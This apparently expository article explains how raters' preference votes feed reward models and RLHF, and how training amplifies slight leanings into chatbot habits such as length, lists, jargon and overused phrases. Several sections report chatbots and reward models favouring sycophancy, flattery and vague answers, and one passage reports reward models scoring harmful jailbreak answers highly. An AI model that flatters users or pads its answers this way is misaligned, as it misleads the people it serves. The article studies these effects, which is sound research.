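The best way to find out whether groups have different tastes is to give them the same answers and instructions. Zhang, Milli and colleagues came close in a separate survey of 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples that the polling company YouGov recruited in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers to each, professionally translated into the local language. Preferences varied widely within every country. Most people in each were near the middle of two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression, but substantial numbers were well to either side. A country's average would therefore be a poor guide to what any one person in it wants. However, the answers were written to differ in values, so the survey can't show whether Italians like longer answers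 than Americans do.

In Community Alignment, where everyone followed the same procedure, Movva and colleagues found that people varied more in their taste for prose or lists than in any other preference they measured. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose. This taste differed by age, education and gender. A related preference, whether a draft such as a letter should follow a template, differed detectably by country. The tests show that the groups differ, but not which group likes lists more or by how much. In a dataset this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

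Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on Community Alignment did much worse on new votes from people with no more than a secondary education. These raters did not differ from the others in their English or the topics they discussed, but almost all of them joined in a second round of recruitment, which Meta ran to include more people with less education. Anything else that changed between the two rounds could therefore look like an effect of education.

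Age had the largest effect on how people ranked chatbots in the study by Petrova and colleagues. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who each talked with two unnamed chatbots at once and then compared them. Among 28 chatbots, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

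Some of this movement is chance, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were too close to separate. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have affected the rankings by ethnicity and politics about as much as the rankings by age. A bigger problem is that participants chose their own topics, so older people may have asked different questions, which Magistral may have been worse at answering. The rankings also combine style with other qualities. On the separate question about communication style, between 17% and 20% of votes were ties at every age, which shows only that older people were about as decisive about style as younger ones.

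*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), by contrast, found that age, gender and education did not significantly predict how people rated therapists' and chatbots' answers to the same questions. But people with more than ten years of therapy rated Llama's answers more favourably, relative to ChatGPT's, than people who had never had therapy. It is unclear from the ratings which feature of Llama's answers they liked.

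Professional expertise may matter more, though the evidence is slight. *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) asked 13 experts and 238 members of the public to choose between survey statements that a language model had generated and ones it had only pretested. Most experts chose the generated statements for all three questions, while the public was fairly evenly divided. The experts also found the generated statements more specific, whereas members of the public said they valued clarity and simplicity over too much detail. This hints that experts might reward detail that other readers don't want, but the study had few experts and questions, and a survey statement is very different from a chatbot's answer. MultiPref would allow a better test because both experts and crowdworkers judged every pair.

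Raters may also change as they get used to chatbots. Bai and colleagues noticed that the gaps between some of their models were narrower than in earlier tests. They attribute this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but suggest that raters' expectations may also have shifted after weeks of talking to better models. They also suspect that experienced raters started more unusual conversations. If so, experience affects the prompts as well as the votes, and comparing new raters with experienced ones would not isolate differences in taste.

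Working conditions could also affect votes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that the same person votes differently as their state changes during the work, and that these shifts carry over into the reward model. A tired rater might, for example, start choosing shorter answers because they take less time to read. Arena voters can stop whenever they like, while a contractor may have hundreds of pairs to finish, so the two could vote differently even if they had the same tastes.

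## How a reward model averages divided opinion

A reward model receives the prompt and the answer but no information about who is rating them, so it gives each answer one score even when raters want different things. That score depends mainly on how many raters prefer the answer, and much less on how strongly they prefer it.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose a chatbot could give a long, medium or short answer to the same question, and that 55% of raters prefer longer answers and 45% prefer shorter ones. Raters' satisfaction runs from 0 to 1.

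| Answer | Satisfaction of the 55% | Satisfaction of the 45% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.855 |
| Short | 0.5 | 1 | 0.725 |

The majority would be almost as happy with the medium answer as with the long one. The minority gets nothing from the long answer but likes the medium one fairly well. The medium answer is therefore the best on average, and the long one is the worst.

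If people always vote for the answer they like more, however, the longer answer wins every comparison by 55 to 45. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives the long answer a score of 0.13, the medium one 0 and the short one −0.13. Training would then push the chatbot towards the long answer, which has the lowest average satisfaction.

Collecting more votes wouldn't help. In another population, the majority's satisfaction with the long, medium and short answers might be 1, 0.2 and 0, and the minority's 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Everyone ranks the answers as before, so the votes are identical, but now the long answer has the highest average satisfaction, 0.915. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by average satisfaction, even with unlimited votes.

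They give the example of an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their votes train the chatbot to leave the grants out. The majority then has slightly less to read, but poorer students miss information they need to afford college.

### What a win is worth

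Binary votes also don't show which improvements matter most. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting dangerous medical advice on one prompt with polishing the wording on another, two improvements that each count as one win.

The proof that this can make training produce the wrong model uses two prompts and two models, each better on a different prompt. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would label the data identically, so any training method that uses only those labels must give both developers the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

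Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked raters how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. A proper list of common data structures instead of an error message was worth 6.34 on their scale, while a slightly more formal and informative definition of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13.

They then trained one model with ordinary DPO and another with a version of DPO fitted to the payments. On held-out pairs, the two did about equally well at producing the preferred answer (51.1% for ordinary DPO and 51.6% for the payment version). The payment version did better when Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged that the answers differed in substance (47.2% to 44.8%), while ordinary DPO did better when it judged that they differed in style (66.7% to 55.6%).

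This is what one would expect if binary votes give style too much weight, but the evidence is weak. The gap on substance is small, and the two style figures equal six-ninths and five-ninths, so they may come from very few pairs.

Payments also cause problems when raters disagree, because richer people can offer more and anyone who knows how the developer will use the figures has a reason to exaggerate. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's figures by that rater's standard deviation, which puts everyone on the same scale but also removes any real difference in how much people care overall.

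### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also work out which voting rule a reward model follows when raters disagree. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. With hidden context, they prove, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule that some elections use:

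Borda count of A = average, over the other answers B, of P(A chosen over B)

With three candidates, this means giving two points to each voter's favourite and one to their second choice. In the example above, the long answer gets 1.10 points per voter, the medium one 1.00 and the short one 0.90.

Training adjusts each answer's score until no further change would reduce the total penalty. With the Bradley-Terry penalty, this happens when each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. In the example, the fitted model predicts that the long answer will get 53.3% of the votes against the medium one and 56.7% against the short one. The true figure is 55% in both cases, so each prediction is wrong, but their total is right. Because predicted wins rise with the score and every answer faces the same rivals, the answer with more wins must end up with the higher score.

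The proof assumes unlimited votes, an equal chance of comparing every pair, and scores that can take any value. Real datasets meet none of these conditions. Most pairs get only a few votes, developers choose which answers to compare, and a neural network has to apply what it learns from one prompt to others. The theorem is best read as describing what training tends to produce. In a small simulation, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from average satisfaction where opinion was divided.

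The reward model does rank answers by average satisfaction if opinions about every answer vary around their average in the same random way. The three-answer example doesn't meet this condition because opinion on the long answer ranges from 0 to 1, while opinion on the medium one ranges only from 0.8 to 0.9.

The Borda count can even fail to rank first an answer that beats every rival. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue above red and red above green, and two rank red above green and green above blue. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red has the higher Borda score, with seven wins to blue's six, because all five people prefer red to green. Without green, blue would win. In the same way, a poor answer that nobody would choose can affect which of two good answers scores higher.

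According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this kind of averaging favours consensus and may explain why some chatbots feel like "the safe average". Whether it does favour consensus depends on how opinion divides. Suppose 40% of raters rank long first and short last, 35% rank them in reverse, and 25% put medium first and are evenly split on second place. Medium then wins with 1.25 points, against 0.925 for long and 0.825 for short, although the fewest raters put it first. In the earlier example, nobody put medium first, and it lost to the majority's favourite.

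### Why hesitant votes help

The three-answer example assumes that people always vote for the answer they prefer, even if only slightly. Real raters waver when they like two answers almost equally, and their wavering is useful.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study raters who each follow their own Bradley-Terry rule. The formula uses the gap in the rater's satisfaction, multiplied by a number k, instead of the gap in scores. A larger k means more consistent votes. In the example with k = 5, someone in the majority chooses long over medium only 62% of the time, because the gap is just 0.1. Someone in the minority chooses medium 98% of the time. The votes now reflect how weak the majority's preference is, and medium beats long by 65 to 35. Medium also beats short, so it gets the highest score.

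Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction a training method delivers. In the example with consistent votes, the distortion is 0.855 / 0.55, or about 1.55. They prove that when each person votes once, every method has a distortion of at least about k/2 for some population, which is 2.5 when k is 5. For RLHF and DPO, the worst-case distortion is at least about k when k is large, and it can grow exponentially with k if the trained model must stay close to the reference model.

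These are worst cases, and a typical group of raters may lose far less. The underlying problem is that a single reward model describes what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain everyone's votes but who may not resemble any of the voters.

The votes in HH-RLHF conflict because some raters chose the more helpful answer and others judged the answers on harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of vote and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, and the model trained on harm votes did so for 3.7%. The combined model did so for 25.1%, which fits neither group's instructions.

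### Five exaggerated features

So far, the reward model's scores have only reflected annotators' votes. Reward models also favour features that most people dislike. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. By vagueness they mean making many broad claims with little detail, which is different from hedging.

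For each feature, they took 100 questions and made pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Isolating one feature is difficult. Long and short answers in an existing dataset tend to differ in other ways too, so comparing them would not show the effect of length alone. Having a language model lengthen an answer is better, but the model may also correct typos, and a higher score could then reflect the corrections.

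In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address this by rewriting each answer twice. A language model lengthens the original answer, then shortens the lengthened version, and the researchers compare the two rewrites. Both have had their typos corrected, so the corrections don't affect the comparison. The method relies on lengthening and shortening having the same side effects, which may not always be true. For example, lengthening could introduce a mistake, and shortening could drop a useful detail.

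Bharadwaj and colleagues scored these pairs with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. On average, the reward models scored the exaggerated version higher in over 60% of pairs. Across the five features, model and human choices differed in 39.4% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

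The results varied widely around the average, depending on the feature. Reward models scored the lengthened answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Models favoured the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people favoured it about as often. On vagueness, the models' preferences differed from people's in more than half of the pairs. A reward model that gives a low score to an honest "I'm not sure" can therefore still give a high score to a broad answer with little specific content.

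The researchers also measured how well the amount of a feature predicted the choices of reward models and people. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so answers with more of a feature tended to get higher scores from the reward models, but people were slightly less likely to choose them.

Some of the disagreement between the reward models and people arises because the raters disagreed with each other. The published agreement rate for length implies that all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority. When two people outvote one, a fourth could easily have changed the result, and even a perfect reward model would often seem wrong. The share of pairs in which people chose the longer answer is more reliable. With 89 pairs, it could plausibly be from 25% to 44%, which is still well below the models' 60.1%. For vagueness, the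 raters agreed more, but they were the researchers themselves, who knew what the study was about.

### Padding and natural length

People disliked the lengthened answers, although length had the strongest link to ratings in PRISM. The two studies varied length in different ways, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

Chen and colleagues compared answers that different chatbots had written from scratch, and longer answers often contain more information. None of the study's other features measured how much an answer explained, so the length effect could include the value of the extra content.

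Bharadwaj and colleagues deliberately removed most of that value. They told GPT-4o to lengthen a finished answer but "change nothing else", then to shorten the result under the same restriction. People were comparing a padded text with a condensed version that had roughly the same content, and unsurprisingly they usually chose the condensed one.

The starting points also differed. PRISM's answers were very short, so another sentence could easily add something. Bharadwaj and colleagues started from GPT-4o's attempt at its most helpful answer, which probably left less to add. PRISM's later turns fit this explanation, because length mattered much less when both answers came from the same chatbot and presumably had more similar content.

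The longer rewrites that often won over the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* were not pure padding either, since Claude was free to add analysis.

Together, these results suggest that people like longer answers that add content but dislike padding. A reward model trained on natural answers has little data from which to learn the difference, because the longer answers in that data usually do contain more.

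### Where the extra bias comes from

The training votes explain part of the reward models' preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn these tendencies as general rules.

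Length is harder to explain this way. It correlated with the recorded choices in the Skywork sample about as much as with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, where they mostly rejected the longer answer. Something other than a simple majority for longer answers must have contributed.

A feature can have a large effect even if it is rare in the data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) filtered UltraFeedback to 71,600 preference pairs with no bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in format, and labelled the formatted one as preferred. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs for each format, in which the answers also differed only in format.

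| Biased pairs added | Test pairs in which the list scored higher | Test pairs in which bold text scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 77.5% | 88.0% |

So few pairs can have this effect because their answers differ only in whether they use a list, so only the list can explain the vote. Most pairs of answers differ in many ways, any of which might explain it. The effect would be smaller in practice, because the researchers had removed all other lists from the data, which left the added pairs as the only evidence about lists even though they made up less than 1% of the data.

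The same thing happened in an existing reward model, FsfairX, without planted pairs. Bold text was rare in its 700,000 training pairs, appearing in 2.4% of preferred answers and 1.7% of rejected ones, yet the model scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of test pairs. It scored the version with lists higher in 68.5%, although lists were much more common in its training data.

Some bias may come from the language model that a developer turns into a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".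 The difference between Gemma and Llama reappeared when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. More preference data reduced the difference, but it persisted.

Christian and colleagues studied values, but *RewardBench 2* (2025) comes closer to style because it compares how reward models score whole answers from different chatbots. Each reward model slightly favoured answers from the model it was built on, even after the researchers accounted for its training data. If that model already writes long answers with many headings, the reward model could favour such answers before any rater has voted.

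### Training on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the five biases by adding pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature is rejected. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer showed the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the preference unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary arena examples.

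The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so the models had not become noticeably worse at judging answers in general.

| Feature | Change in how often models favour it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
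|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. For length, the models chose padded answers less often overall but were not reliably better at picking the particular answers people preferred.

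The risk of this method is that the new pairs train a reward model to score a feature lower whether or not people like it. People favored structure about as much as the models did and sycophantic answers more often, so the models had no excess preference for either feature to remove. A developer therefore needs human votes on each feature before deciding to train against it.

The researchers also combined the new pairs for length, jargon and vagueness in a single round of training. The share of pairs in which the lengthened answer scored higher fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the 33.7% in which people chose it.

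## How training turns a slight lean into a habit

A reward model that scores long answers slightly higher than short ones can produce a chatbot that almost always writes long answers. Training keeps raising the probability of higher-scoring answers until the penalty for drifting from the reference model outweighs the gain in score. The weight of that penalty, β, therefore largely determines how much training amplifies a slight preference.

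### From 55% of the votes to 98% of the answers

The trade-off between score and penalty has an exact solution, which Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use to study what happens to minority tastes:

new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(score / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same solution, provided that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model.

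Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write a long answer or a short one, and 55% of raters choose the long one. The Bradley-Terry model then scores the long answer 0.20 higher, and the odds of the chatbot writing it are exp(0.20 / β) to 1.

| β | Odds of a long answer | Share of answers that are long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
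| 0.01 | Over 500 million to 1 | Practically 100% |

At β = 1, the chatbot's answers split in the same proportions as the raters' votes. Smaller values exaggerate the majority, because dividing the gap by β raises the odds among raters to the power of 1/β. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes that power between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, and at β = 0.1 the chatbot gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

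In the example with β = 0.1, the chatbot stops at 88% long answers because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the score. Moving from 50% to 88% raises the average score by about 0.077 and adds about 0.033 to the penalty. Moving to 100% would add only 0.024 more to the score but another 0.036 to the penalty.

The result also depends on how often the reference model gives each kind of answer. If it wrote long answers 20% of the time instead of 50%, the chatbot would write them 65% of the time at β = 0.1. If it wrote them 1% of the time, the chatbot would write them 7% of the time. The chatbot would never give an answer that the reference model never gives, whatever that answer's score.

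Real training only approaches this solution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains that reinforcement-learning algorithms approximate it if they run nearly to completion on a flexible enough model. The example also assumes that the scores match the votes exactly and that the chatbot has only two possible answers. In practice, reward models add errors of their own, and answers differ in many ways at once, so a preference for length competes with preferences for accuracy, tone and other qualities.

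Values of β aren't comparable between projects either. If a developer divides every score by ten, a β of 0.1 has the effect that a β of 1 had before. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that the solution isn't necessarily more uniform than human writing, since its uniformity depends on the scores and the reference model. The percentages in the table therefore show how steeply the effect can grow but don't predict how a particular chatbot will behave.

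### When a few answers decide the outcome

Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when training makes a trait more common. They were studying sycophancy, but their proof applies to any trait. The trait becomes more common if exp(score / β) is higher on average for the reference model's answers that have it than for those that don't, where a smaller β means stronger training. When training is gentle, this amounts to comparing the average scores, but when it is strong, a few answers with exceptionally high scores can outweigh all the others.

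Suppose every short answer scores 0.1, while 5% of long answers score 1 and the rest score 0. Long answers score lower on average, at 0.05. If the model starts out equally likely to give a short or long answer, training with β = 1 reduces the share of long answers to 49.6%. Training with β = 0.1 raises it to 99.8%, and nearly all of those answers come from the high-scoring 5%. Users would benefit if the scores reflected quality, but they would get a long answer nearly every time.

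The shift also depends on how much the reference model's answers vary. It is largest when about half of them have the trait and shrinks towards zero when nearly all or nearly none do. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training can amplify a bias in the scores but can't create one, so the bias has to come from the reward model and, ultimately, from the votes it was trained on.

A similar effect occurs without any further training. A developer can have the model write several answers and show the user the highest-scoring one. Suppose each answer were equally likely to be long or short. If long answers always scored 0.20 higher and nothing else affected the score, the best of eight answers would be long 255 times out of 256. A lead of 0.01 would give the same result, because only the ranking matters.

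Exaggerating the majority's preference can be useful when the minority is mistaken. Slocum and colleagues note that much of the disagreement among HH-RLHF's raters may be random error. If 55% of raters choose the correct date of a battle and the others misread the question, a chatbot that gives the correct date 98% of the time is an improvement. But if raters disagree about length and 45% prefer shorter answers, the same exaggeration gives them a short answer only 2% of the time.

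Training can also form habits from choices that raters hardly care about. A rater with no strong preference between two synonyms will choose each about half the time, but the fully trained chatbot could use one of them almost exclusively.

### Length in three early experiments

By 2023, researchers had noticed that answers grew longer during RLHF, but they mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) first showed in detail that much of RLHF's measured gain came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. WebGPT contains human raters' choices between long answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange. RLCD uses no human votes; a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with instructions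 to be helpful in one and unhelpful in the other.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in score that length does not explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of the PPO model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

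To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers whose lengths differed by at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared scores before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, scores hardly rose within groups, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers. On Stack, the original answers were already close to the maximum length, so there was less room to raise scores by lengthening them.

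The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on length, with the highest score at a chosen target length. AI judges compared the resulting model's answers with those from the imitation model. The answers from the model trained on length alone won about as often as those from the model trained on the full reward model.

But longer answers didn't always win more often. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the imitation model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting made the difference, since it discourages repetition and leaves fuller description as the easiest way to write more. When they removed the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens but won only 53% of the time.

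Raters preferred longer answers only slightly more often than shorter ones. The WebGPT reward model predicted their choices correctly 61.5% of the time, so it had learned little about what they wanted, but its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Training against those scores more than doubled the length of the answers. Tripling the weight of the penalty cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, as the formula predicts, but barely changed the lengths on the other two datasets.

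These results probably understate how much the answers improved, because comparing only answers of equal length leaves out any useful information in the extra words. The win rates may overstate the improvement if the AI judges themselves favour long answers.

### PRISM's raters judge a model trained on their votes

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how raters' votes turn into a model's habits. The researchers trained a model on the PRISM ratings, then invited 530 of the original raters, from 52 countries, to judge it two years after giving those ratings. Without knowing which model was which, participants talked with four side by side about a subject of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing.

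All four started from a Llama 3.1 Instruct model, usually the one with 8 billion parameters. The first was the 8-billion-parameter model, unchanged. The second was trained with DPO on all participants' PRISM votes. The third was trained on the same votes but also had a short set of learned numbers for each participant, which adjusted its answers to that person's taste. The fourth had no extra training, but its prompt included a written description of the participant.

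| Model | Share of participants' first choices | Rating relative to the unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on votes, with personal adjustment | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's votes | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unchanged | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Participants made their first choices after seeing one answer from each model, and gave ratings out of 100 after the full conversation. Most of the benefit came from training on everyone's votes, and adjusting for each person added only about 1.5 rating points.

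The trained models also wrote more. Their first answers averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unchanged model and 262 for the one with the personal description. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that participants would choose an answer by 1.57, so the trained models' 49 extra characters over the unchanged model would multiply the odds by about 1.25. The odds of choosing the model trained on everyone's votes were 1.31 times those of choosing the unchanged model, or 1.46 times with personal adjustment. If length caused these choices, it could account for most of the first advantage and over half of the second.

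The researchers' own analysis supports this. When they controlled for length, the advantage of the model trained on everyone's votes shrank sharply, while the personally adjusted model kept a clear lead over the unchanged one. Learning an individual's taste therefore seems to have a small benefit beyond making answers longer. The model with the personal description did poorly mostly because its answers were shorter.

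Other traits changed along with length. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits, then compared the two models trained on votes with the two that were not. They also estimated how ratings changed with each trait when length and the other traits stayed the same.

| Trait | Change with training | Rating points per extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity (concrete, tailored content) | +0.46 | +4.88 |
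| Sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting as a friend instead of a tool) | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness (taking clear positions instead of hedging) | −0.11 | No detectable effect |

Training strengthened the three traits that participants rewarded. The increase in specificity is welcome, since that trait earned the most points. But relationship-seeking grew the most, even though it earned the fewest. It may have been easier to change, because training has more effect on traits that already vary in the starting model's answers.

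The trained models were slightly less opinionated, so they hedged slightly more. But Zhou and colleagues found that, after RLHF, models that had to state their confidence expressed certainty more often than doubt. How training affects the firmness of answers may therefore depend on the votes and on what people ask. Many PRISM conversations were about controversial subjects, where participants gave lower ratings to definitive opinions.

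The experiment measures only the last step of a longer process. Meta had already trained the starting model on other preferences, so its 306-character answers and its tone reflected earlier votes. The trait scores come from an AI judge whose repeated scores agreed closely, but people might score the conversations differently. People still preferred the trained models in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the PRISM training had not covered, so the effects of the votes spread beyond the kinds of questions raters had judged.

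### Other places a habit can come from

The evidence on length covers every step from the votes to the finished chatbot. Other habits are harder to trace. A chatbot may have learned a phrase, for example, from the web pages in its original training text, from the demonstrations it later imitated, or from answers that other chatbots wrote. Researchers can narrow down the source by comparing versions of the same model from different stages of training.

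Further training changes a base model's writing style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their fully trained versions continue the same openings from human texts. The fully trained versions' text was less like human writing, and detectors more often identified it as AI-written. This comparison measures the combined effect of all the later training, including the demonstrations.

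The demonstrations may affect how varied a chatbot's writing is more than the votes do. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many continuations remained plausible at each step while models wrote stories. In one open series of models, imitating demonstrations caused the largest drop in that number. Preference training then reduced it further, from 2.35 to 2.17 with DPO and to 2.19 with PPO. Other training recipes gave different patterns, so this isn't a general rule.

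### Favourite words

Words such as "delve" and "intricate" became well known as signs of AI writing. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters' choices could explain the overuse of such words. They had the base and fully trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the trained model used it 51.4 times. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

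The exact percentages mean little, because 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in the base model's output. The overall pattern is much more reliable. The trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in the trained model's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

The researchers then tested whether people prefer text that contains these words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with the same content and about the same length, one with many of the words and one with few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. They excluded nearly half of the votes, mostly from participants who failed attention checks. In the remaining votes, people chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

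No single rater would notice a preference this weak, but under the formula it could still matter. If a chatbot started out equally likely to write either version, after training it would write the one with more of the words 72% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.99% of the time at β = 0.01.

However, the explanation fails for "nuanced", the word that increased most. People chose the version with more of the words only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Training on votes like these should have made the word rarer. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to participants and put them off, as "delve" does to many readers. The raters whose votes trained Llama may not have reacted this way, since they worked before people learned to recognise these words as signs of AI.

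The comparison between the two Llama models can't separate the effect of votes from that of demonstrations, because the trained version had learned from both. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most likely cause of the overused words, partly because nobody had shown that demonstrations lead to them. Later work on sentence patterns makes demonstrations harder to rule out.

### "Not X but Y"

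Chatbots often reject one idea to assert another, as in "This isn't a setback, it's a lesson." Peng, Jing and colleagues studied the Mandarin version of this pattern in *Not X, but When* (2026). It appeared 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely in text from five commercial models as in a collection of human texts. In just over half of the 307 uses they examined, the sentence was correct but the contrast was unnecessary, for example because nobody had suggested the rejected idea.

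They also tracked the "not X, but Y" pattern through the training of five families of open models. It became more common in all five after the models were trained to imitate demonstrations. It rose again after DPO in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families with released versions from that stage. This fits their preference data, in which chosen answers contained the pattern more often than rejected ones, by 14.7% for Tülu 3 and 26.5% for OLMo 2. Three of five reward models also tended to favour "not X, but Y" over the same content written as "Y, not X".

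Yet these open models rarely used the pattern even after training. Ten of the twelve versions used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in the human texts and 2.4 to 8.7 for the commercial models. Training on public demonstrations and preference data seems to increase use of the pattern, but it doesn't reproduce the habit people complain about.

The evidence on the English phrase "rather than" is less consistent. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that the phrase's rate in papers on language technology was seven times as high in 2026 as in 2019. They also tested whether raters favour answers containing the phrase when both answers are equally long. In two datasets of human votes, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, the phrase multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.37 and 1.24, so it would win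 about 58% and 55% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. GPT-4's votes in UltraFeedback showed no such preference, and GPT-4o's votes in the Tülu 3 data showed a weak one, with the odds multiplied by 1.09.

Reward models also tended to give higher scores to sentences containing "rather than". The researchers took sentences from real papers and replaced each "rather than" clause with one of the same length that made no contrast. Four reward models scored the original higher in 67% to 71% of cases.

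Given votes and scores like these, one would expect preference training to make the phrase more common. Zamaraeva and colleagues had models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, and counted how often the models used the phrase.

| Writer | Uses per 1,000 words, 2019 topics | Uses per 1,000 words, 2026 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the real papers | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| Tülu 3 8B after demonstrations | 0.04 | 0.44 |
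| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final version | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
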